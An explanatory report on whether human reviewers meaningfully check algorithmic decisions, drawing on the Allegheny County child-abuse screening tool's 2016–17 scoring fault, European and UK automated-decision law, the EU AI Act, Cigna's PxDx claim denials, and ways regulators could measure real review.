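Staff at the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, can check a computer's risk score against what the caller said and the family's records. This is a better check than a detective's second look at two faces, which relies on the same resemblance that produced the match. In 2016 and 2017, a software fault gave hotline staff many wrong scores on real reports of abuse and neglect, and researchers later examined how often staff had followed them.

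### A score from 1 to 20

When someone calls the hotline, a call screener writes down the allegations, looks up the people involved and recommends whether the county should investigate. A supervisor makes the final decision. Since August 2016, screeners and supervisors have also had a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, software meant to identify high-risk families when the call is vague or incomplete.

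*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the first version. One statistical model estimated the chance that the county would place a child outside the home, and another estimated the chance that someone would report the child again. Both used county records on everyone in the report, including records of earlier child-welfare contact, criminal justice and behavioural health. The software ranked each probability on a scale from 1 to 20, with each step covering about 5% of children. It displayed the highest score that either model gave to any child in the report. If the report involved one child, who scored 15 for a new report and 17 for placement, the screener saw 17.

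A placement score of 18 or more for any child triggered a "mandatory screen-in" flag. Staff could still decline to investigate, but only if a supervisor approved.

A risk score is only a rank, so 20 out of 20 does not mean near certainty. In *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with a similar tool elsewhere, a score of 15 meant a 14% chance that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years, and a score of 20 meant a 48% chance. The software displayed these percentages in a corner of the screen, but workers seem to have discussed only the scores.

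A high risk score, even a correct one, isn't enough to decide whether to investigate. A child with a long history may be at high risk even though the new allegation doesn't meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect. Staff who decline to investigate such a report may be right.

### Zeros in place of family histories

The fault was in the queries that fetched a family's data. Some of them returned zero when the records contained something else, so the software could score a family as if part of its history did not exist. Staff could still see the correct entries in the county's database. (Some scores also differed because the facts changed after the call, for instance when staff identified a different person as the alleged abuser.)

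The researchers recalculated each score from the corrected data and compared it with the score staff had seen. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) gave counts for 10,946 reports in a follow-up with the same main title. The displayed score was too low in 53% of them, too high in 24% and exactly right in 22%. Most errors were small, and about 10% of cases were off by more than five points.

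A small error could still remove a flag, as these counts from the follow-up show.

| | Flag shown | No flag shown |
|---|---|---|
| Report should have had a flag | 891 | 1,958 |
| Report should not have had a flag | 41 | 8,056 |

The fault hid more than two-thirds of the flags and created only 41 false ones, so the data are much better for studying omission errors (missed families) than commission errors (needless investigations).

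### Which wrong scores staff followed

De-Arteaga and colleagues found that, among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the others. If staff had simply followed the screen, families with the same displayed score would have had the same chance of an investigation. Investigators then offered services to more than half of the first group and 15% of the second. According to later interviews, investigators don't see the score, so their decisions are fairly independent evidence that the hotline staff had chosen well.

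The missing flags also did little damage. Staff investigated about 77% of the reports that should have been flagged, whether or not the flag appeared. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no drop in this rate even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. The Swedish radiologists who read old mammograms with AI did worse in this respect, missing 39 cancers they had found without it.

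Staff did not simply ignore the tool, which would also have avoided these errors. They investigated 77% of reports that qualified for a flag, up from 65% of reports that would have qualified before the tool existed. For all other reports, the share investigated fell from 61% to 49%. Oddly, the rise included reports whose flag was missing. Fogliato and colleagues note that most of these still had fairly high scores on the screen, and suggest that the tool may have made staff pay more attention to family histories in general.

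The evidence on scores that were too high is weaker. For most displayed scores, staff investigated over-scored families about as often as correctly scored ones, but at the top of the scale they investigated over-scored families less often. In the 2020 analysis, they investigated 66% of all flagged reports and 57% of those flagged wrongly. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude from this that staff followed wrong scores less often even where overriding them required a supervisor's approval.

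The follow-up counted only 41 reports with a wrong flag, so a nine-point difference could easily be chance. The odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high for these reports as for similar ones with no flag. Families with a wrong flag were also less likely to end up receiving services. The investigation result had a p-value of 0.02, which missed the researchers' threshold of 0.01, and they describe the pattern as a slight tendency towards automation bias. The two findings are compatible, because staff may have given a wrong flag less weight than a right one but more than it deserved.

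The approval rule may explain part of this. A screener who thinks a score is too low can recommend an investigation, but one who thinks a flagged score is too high has to persuade a supervisor. The county may reasonably consider a missed case of abuse worse than an unnecessary investigation. But the rule gives staff less authority to correct scores that are too high than scores that are too low, and they seem to have corrected the high ones less often.

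### What the records can't prove

The errors weren't random, since the researchers could predict their size from other data much better than by guessing. Families with longer records were probably more likely to get a wrong score, because a false zero changes nothing for a family with no history. Among families with the same correct score, the odds that staff would investigate were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low. If staff had done no more than correct for the fault, they would have treated both groups alike. The under-scored families were probably riskier in ways that neither score captured, which would account for some of the gap between 60% and 30%.

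Whether staff realised that a particular score was wrong is also unknown. They may have based their decisions on the allegations and given the score little thought. One visible warning was that, for roughly the first four months, the software gave newborns a score of 0 on a scale that starts at 1. This may have made some staff suspicious of the other scores.

The recalculated score is only what the software would have displayed without the fault, and it can also be wrong about a child's risk. Investigation outcomes are a better test, but they exist only for the families that staff chose to investigate. The study also covers a single county, and the paper notes that randomly assigning wrong scores to real children would be unethical.

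Whether reviewers can catch an error also depends on the kind of error. Anyone who opened the records could see the history that the software had missed. If the software had read the history correctly but given it too much weight, reviewers could not have found the mistake in the records.

### Why staff could disagree with the score

De-Arteaga and colleagues mainly credit the information staff had besides the score. Staff had the call and the original records, and the score was only one input to their decision. Many had learned the job before the tool existed, so they could interpret raw records without it. Staff hired later may be less able to do this. The tool also gave no reasons for its scores. An explanation might have exposed the false zeros, but it might also have convinced staff that they didn't need to open the records.

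The researchers also stress that staff had the authority to contradict the tool. Both explanations are informed guesses, because the study had no comparison group that lacked the records or the authority.

Later fieldwork supports the first guess. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors at the hotline. In one case, staff attributed a high score to the father's record and overrode it because they knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, the score was low, but staff decided to investigate because the caller described worrying behaviour by a visiting relative whom the score didn't account for. Screeners also discounted high scores that seemed to result from separated parents repeatedly reporting each other.

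### Pressure not to override too often

The same interviews suggest that staff had less authority in practice than they had formally. Some had attended or heard about monthly meetings at which an analytics team discussed how often staff overrode the flag. Nobody had told them of a limit on overrides, but they sensed that there was one, and some said they occasionally agreed with a high score against their own judgment. Each override required a written explanation. Staff who used it to report a problem with the score sometimes got a reply explaining why the score was right. Staff believed they disagreed with the tool less than they once had.

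A limit on overrides can force reviewers to accept errors. Suppose 10 of 100 flags are wrong and managers tolerate only five overrides. Even a perfect reviewer would then have to follow five wrong flags. Managers would learn more by rechecking a sample of decisions, including those where staff agreed with the tool, than by counting overrides.

Staff may not notice how much the score affects them. One screener told the researchers that the score had never changed their recommendation. While being observed, the same screener switched from recommending no investigation to recommending one after seeing a high score, saying "I have to recommend it". The score was below the level that triggers a flag.

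Most staff knew little about how the tool worked. The county deliberately withheld details so that they wouldn't adjust the inputs to get the score they wanted, but this secrecy also makes faults harder to recognise. One supervisor saw a score fall from 14 to 7 without any apparent change in the inputs, and had no way to tell whether that was normal. Thirteen interviews can't establish how common these experiences are, but they suggest that the good results of 2016 and 2017 may not last by themselves.

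The research on the fault concerns a version of the tool that the county has since replaced. Version 2 came into use in December 2018, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). Kawakami and colleagues say that the newer model considers the type of allegation and no longer uses public welfare records. The department's *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) still describes screeners generating a score for each report, and the department's web page also presents the tool as in use.

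### Decisions about Black and white children

Much of the same team examined whether staff changed the tool's effect on racial disparities. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) corrects the team's results using better data from the county. The table shows the share of reported children whose cases staff investigated, and the share whose cases they would have investigated if they had followed the tool every time.

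| | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The gap hardly changed after the tool was introduced, so staff mainly kept the tool from widening it. Part of the difference in the last row arises because relying on the tool alone would have led to investigations of more children overall. When Fogliato and colleagues kept the total number of investigations the same and compared reports involving Black children with all others, the gap was 15 points for the tool alone and 9 for staff using it.

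Some staff gave less weight to old records. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), the team's own summary, quotes a worker who considered a prison term from ten years ago irrelevant to a child's situation today.

A smaller gap doesn't prove that the decisions were better. In the original analysis, the tool alone was more accurate than staff using it (51.0% against 46.5%). With the corrected data, staff were slightly more accurate (50.4% against 48.4%), and Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. Accuracy is difficult to compare here because the decision affects the outcome. The county can place a child in foster care only if it gets involved with the family.

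### Why lay people did worse with pretrial risk scores

Experiments that Green and Chen published in 2019 seem to show the opposite. Lay participants predicted how defendants would behave if released before trial, with a risk score to help them. The participants could not judge how accurate the score or their own predictions were.

The most plausible explanation is that hotline screeners may have relevant information that the tool lacks. Kawakami and colleagues note that in much laboratory research the AI has all the relevant information that the person has, and often more. Participants in those studies have little basis for overruling it. A screener may know that a father is in jail, which can be a good reason to reject a high score however accurate the tool is on average.

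Experience and responsibility may also matter. Hotline staff make these decisions every day and know that a real child could be harmed, while a participant in an online study has much less to lose. But training can't be the whole explanation, since many radiologists and physicians followed wrong advice in their own field. The errors also differ. The hotline's software had missed facts in the records, whereas a pretrial score can be wrong because nobody can predict what a particular defendant will do.

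The two results may also conflict less than they seem to, because Green and Chen tested whether people could judge accuracy, while De-Arteaga and colleagues looked only at decisions, which don't show how reliable the hotline staff thought the scores were. In later interviews, staff were mostly right about which factors the tool used but sometimes misjudged their effect, and some distrusted the tool as a whole. Such distrust can turn into algorithm aversion, a form of under-reliance in which people ignore a useful tool after seeing it make mistakes. In 2016 and 2017, though, distrust may have helped by giving staff a reason to keep reading the records.

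## Laws that require a human decision-maker

Allegheny County chose to let its hotline staff overrule the risk score. In Europe, the law often requires an organisation to involve a person when software makes an important decision about someone. This requirement protects people only if the reviewer can actually change the outcome, so courts and regulators have had to work out how to tell when a review is only nominal.

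### The incentive to add a reviewer

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal consequences for them or affects them about as seriously. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. An organisation can still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

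These protections depend on the word "solely" in Article 22. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* describes processing as automated when it happens without human intervention. If that description is taken literally, an employee who clicks "confirm" on every refusal would take those refusals out of Article 22. The applicants would lose their right to contest them, and would be worse off than if the organisation had admitted that its software makes the decisions.

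In 2019 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, summarised its own guidance and that of its EU counterparts on human review. The guidance requires reviewers to weigh up and interpret the system's recommendation, not apply it routinely, and to have the authority and competence to go against it. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) adds that the ICO wanted organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs.

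In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a case in which Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found the human involvement little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge those employees had.

### When a credit score is the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders a score that estimates how likely someone is to repay a loan, based on how people with similar characteristics have behaved. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and roughly explained how it calculates scores, but it refused to disclose which factors it had used and how much each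 one counted because it considered this a trade secret. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) set out three conditions for Article 22 to apply. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The court interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability, and nobody disputed that software had produced the score. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU concluded that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision, which Article 22 prohibits unless an exception applies.

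The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The ruling bases the test on an output's effect rather than its label. A score that nearly always determines the outcome is a decision, even if the company calls it "information" and a loan officer signs every refusal. The reasoning doesn't depend on whether the score is accurate. Even someone with a correct score may want to know how the company arrived at it.

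The ruling leaves open how strong the influence has to be. Verfassungsblog (2023) observes that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of what lenders do, and the judgment sets no percentage. A high refusal rate also doesn't prove that the score determines lenders' decisions, because many people with low scores have low incomes or large debts, and a conscientious loan officer who never saw the score might refuse most of them too. Separating the two explanations would require seeing what lenders do when the score is wrong. A software fault in Allegheny County made this kind of comparison possible. Michalsons notes that the CJEU left the German court to decide whether national law authorises this kind of scoring.

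In February 2025 the CJEU ruled on what people can find out about such decisions. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a ten-euro-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If a company claims the explanation would reveal trade secrets, a regulator or court must weigh the competing interests.

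Knowing the reason for a decision makes the affected person a more useful reviewer. Someone who learns that a missed payment lowered their score can often show that the payment was never due, and their bank statements are independent evidence. But they can do this only after the lender has refused them, when the error has already taken effect.

### The UK's test of "meaningful human involvement"

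The UK inherited Article 22 and has since replaced it. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the use of software to assess someone's personal characteristics. Ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on what counts as meaningful. The new rules came fully into force in February 2026.

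The ICO's draft guidance makes the test more concrete. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) lists five things that a human reviewer should do or have:

- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take account of the data and factors behind the decision.

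The reviewer has to do this for every person before the decision takes effect. Spot checks aren't enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. The organisation should also record what the reviewer did. This guidance was still a draft in August 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). A statutory code will follow, and courts will have to take it into account.

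The ICO found that many employers would fail this test. Most employers it spoke to said their recruitment software only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and selected candidates themselves. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a tool that marks applicants red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the green candidates and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers those rejections solely automated, so two applicants for the same job can receive different kinds of decision, one made by a manager and one by the software.

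The rejected candidates are also those for whom review matters most. An interviewer will probably notice if the tool wrongly marks someone green, but the employer never finds out about a candidate wrongly marked red if nobody reads the application.

The new UK law weakens the incentive to pretend that a person decides. Employers can now automate most significant decisions openly if they inform people and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, objected to the bill because people would lose the right not to have computers make significant decisions about them, except where the decision uses specially protected data, such as health records.

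Openly automating a decision can be reasonable where the AI system is accurate and well calibrated, as in the fact-checking experiment. But a right to contest the decision helps only people who suspect an error and have the energy to pursue it. Some employers may also still claim that a human was involved, because that spares them from providing the safeguards.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

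The EU's AI Act goes further than Article 22 in describing what a human overseer should be able to do. It covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and policing. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, spot malfunctions and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system.

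Article 14 mentions automation bias by name, which is unusual for a law. Providers must enable overseers to stay aware that they may rely too much on the system's output, especially when the system makes recommendations for a person to decide on. Article 26 separately requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems* sets out.

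Awareness is a weak remedy, as the warned participants in the city-photo experiment and the AI-trained physicians in Pakistan showed. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately address the design and context that cause automation bias, and that the awareness duty will be hard to enforce. A provider can put a warning in the manual, but the deployer decides how many cases an employee has to clear in a day. The deployer's duty to provide "support" could be read as including enough time, although the article doesn't mention time.

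For certain biometric systems, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border control where it would be disproportionate. Two officers comparing the same pair of lookalikes could easily make the same mistake, so the requirement offers less protection than a rule requiring other evidence before an arrest.

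None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. National Law Review reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July.

| High-risk system | Old start date | New start date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone, such as software that ranks job applicants | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Part of a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

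Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives both new dates. Until then, Article 22 remains the EU's main general protection against decisions that software makes alone.

### Doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each denial

Many US states require a doctor to be involved before an insurer rejects a claim as medically unnecessary. The American health insurer Cigna's use of a system called PxDx is a useful case for judging when such review becomes nominal. PxDx compared the procedure on a claim with the diagnoses for which the company considered it justified. If they didn't match, the claim went onto a list for one of Cigna's doctors to deny.

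ProPublica's March 2023 article *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* reported that the doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, according to internal documents. A former Cigna doctor said it took about ten seconds to submit 50 denials at a time, without opening the patients' files.

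At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time in total. Two minutes each, hardly enough to open a file and read the main entries, would have taken 10,000 hours. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses the underlying constraint as

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of outputs, L is the time needed to review one properly, and C is the reviewers' available time. If the left side is larger, the share of the necessary review that can take place is at most C ÷ (V × L). With two minutes as the standard, Cigna's doctors did 1% of it.

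Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was simple sorting technology, not AI, and that it helped pay doctors faster for common, low-cost procedures. It also said that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody was denied care, and that patients or their doctors could correct the codes or appeal.

Some of this is fair, since comparing two codes is a mechanical task that software can do well, and a wrong denial of a blood test does less harm than a wrong denial of surgery. But whether PxDx counts as AI has no bearing on whether the doctors reviewed the claims. A code also can't show why a particular patient needed a test, which a doctor could have found in the file. Appeals are a limited safeguard too, because Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal, according to ProPublica.

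Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed. Under their health plans, a medical director was supposed to decide what was medically necessary. The judge accepted that leaving this decision to the PxDx algorithm, as the patients alleged Cigna had done, would violate the plans' terms. He did not decide whether the allegations were true.

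States have passed laws on who may deny a claim. In California, since January 2025, only a physician or another qualified health professional, not AI, can deny care as medically unnecessary, and they have to consider the patient's medical history and circumstances. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires a medical director to review each such denial individually and use independent medical judgment, without relying solely on someone else's recommendation.

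Arizona's law better addresses the problem in the Cigna case because it specifies how a denial must be reviewed as well as who must review it. If a law required only a physician's signature, Cigna's doctors could have complied by clicking to approve each of the 300,000 denials. Neither state sets a minimum review time or requires insurers to measure how many wrong denials their doctors catch, so a regulator would still have to establish what happened in each case.

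### Ben Green's objection to oversight rules

The legal tests so far assume that a person with enough time, training and authority can catch an AI system's errors. Ben Green disputed this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), after examining 41 policies that call for some form of human oversight. He argued that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect, drawing on research that includes his own experiments with Yiling Chen on pretrial risk scores.

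Green's second argument is that a rule that doesn't work can be worse than no rule. An agency can defend a flawed system by saying that a person makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, it can blame that person, who had little chance of preventing the error. The managers who bought the system and set the workload then escape responsibility. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a worker in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

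In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the economist Johannes Walter says too many people think they no longer have to worry about AI once a human looks over it.

The evidence on whether people can review software's outputs effectively is more mixed than Green's argument suggests. Allegheny's hotline staff and the most experienced readers of the aneurysm scans resisted many wrong outputs, and both groups had something to check them against. Green's argument is stronger for decisions where the reviewer knows nothing that the software doesn't, because a law can authorize the reviewer to disagree but can't provide a good reason to.

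His point about legitimacy holds even if reviewers catch some errors. Suppose an agency would reject a system that wrongs 100 people a year, but accepts it because reviewers are supposed to catch 90 of those errors. If they catch only 30, the system harms 70 people a year, and the agency would not have used it without the promise of oversight.

Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, accepts that overseers are fallible and proposes designing institutions to account for their errors. His *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) borrows from how democracies limit officials' power. Overseers would have to justify their decisions, serve for limited periods and answer for what they do, and some decisions would need more than one person. Laux also distinguishes oversight that is part of making a decision from oversight that corrects it afterwards, because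 the two need different safeguards.

These checks address problems that telling people about automation bias can't. An employee who has to give a reason for agreeing must at least think of one, and someone from outside the department has less to lose by disagreeing. But a second reviewer can make the first one careless, as in the Chicago Housing Authority case. Institutional checks also take time, and a growing workload can exceed the reviewers' capacity. Naito calculates that if the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones that point by only 2.6 years. The result is theoretical, and Naito intends it for areas such as patent applications and court filings, where anyone can submit more material.

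Green wants to place the burden of proof on the agency. Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to show why the decision needs one and give evidence that people can oversee the algorithm as proposed. The public or its representatives would then review this case and could reject it. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* calls this a move from human oversight to institutional oversight and recommends it as a promising approach for the EU.

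Testing reviewers first seems right, because an agency can then discover that they catch only 30 errors in 100 before anyone gets hurt. But the evidence can go out of date. Reviewers may become less watchful after a year without visible mistakes, and a new version of the system may fail in new ways, so the agency would have to repeat the test. Democratic approval also fits a welfare office better than a private insurer, although a regulator could demand the same evidence from both.

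### Measuring whether review is real

Time per case is the easiest thing for a regulator to measure, because most software records it. A very short time, such as 1.2 seconds for a medical claim, can prove that no real review took place. But employees can leave a case open without working on it, so a long time is little evidence of a real review, and a minimum time would encourage them to do this. Skilled reviewers can also be legitimately fast. The Swedish radiologists averaged 21 seconds per mammogram without AI.

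Changes in review time can be more informative than a fixed threshold. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. After a promotion, they searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. A regulator could look for a similar drop in review time after an organisation introduces AI or raises its targets, and then check whether quality also fell.

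The override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change, is also easy to record. A rate of zero over thousands of varied cases is suspicious, but very different reviewers can have the same rate. In this invented example, three reviewers each see 1,000 outputs and override 40.

| Reviewer | Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs overridden | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with an accurate system | 40 | 40 | 100% |
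| Careless, with an inaccurate system | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| Picks overrides at random, with an accurate system | 40 | about 2 | about 4% |

All three reviewers override 4% of outputs. If a regulator required at least 5%, the first reviewer would have to override ten correct outputs to comply. A maximum would instead push reviewers to accept wrong outputs, and some of Allegheny's hotline staff already felt pressure to agree with the score.

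Planting known errors comes closest to measuring the detection rate. The organisation needs a fair number of them, because a reviewer who catches 14 out of 20 might have a true detection rate anywhere from about 48% to 85%. The result also depends on who designs the errors, since crude ones make reviewers look better than they are. Reviewers who know they are being tested may also read more carefully than usual.

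Planted errors that reviewers miss can also harm real people if nobody removes them before they take effect. An insurer could avoid this by using old claims whose correct outcome it knows. But a reviewer working on an old claim can't phone the patient's doctor to ask about a missing detail, so the test leaves out some of the independent evidence that makes review work.

Despite these problems, a regulator can use a detection rate to estimate how many wrong decisions reviewers approved, which the organisation's ordinary records can't show. Suppose that reviewers catch 70% of planted errors and also correct 140 genuine errors in 10,000 decisions. If genuine errors are as hard to spot as planted ones, there were about 200 of them, and reviewers approved wrong decisions for about 60 people. If genuine errors are harder to spot, the number is higher.
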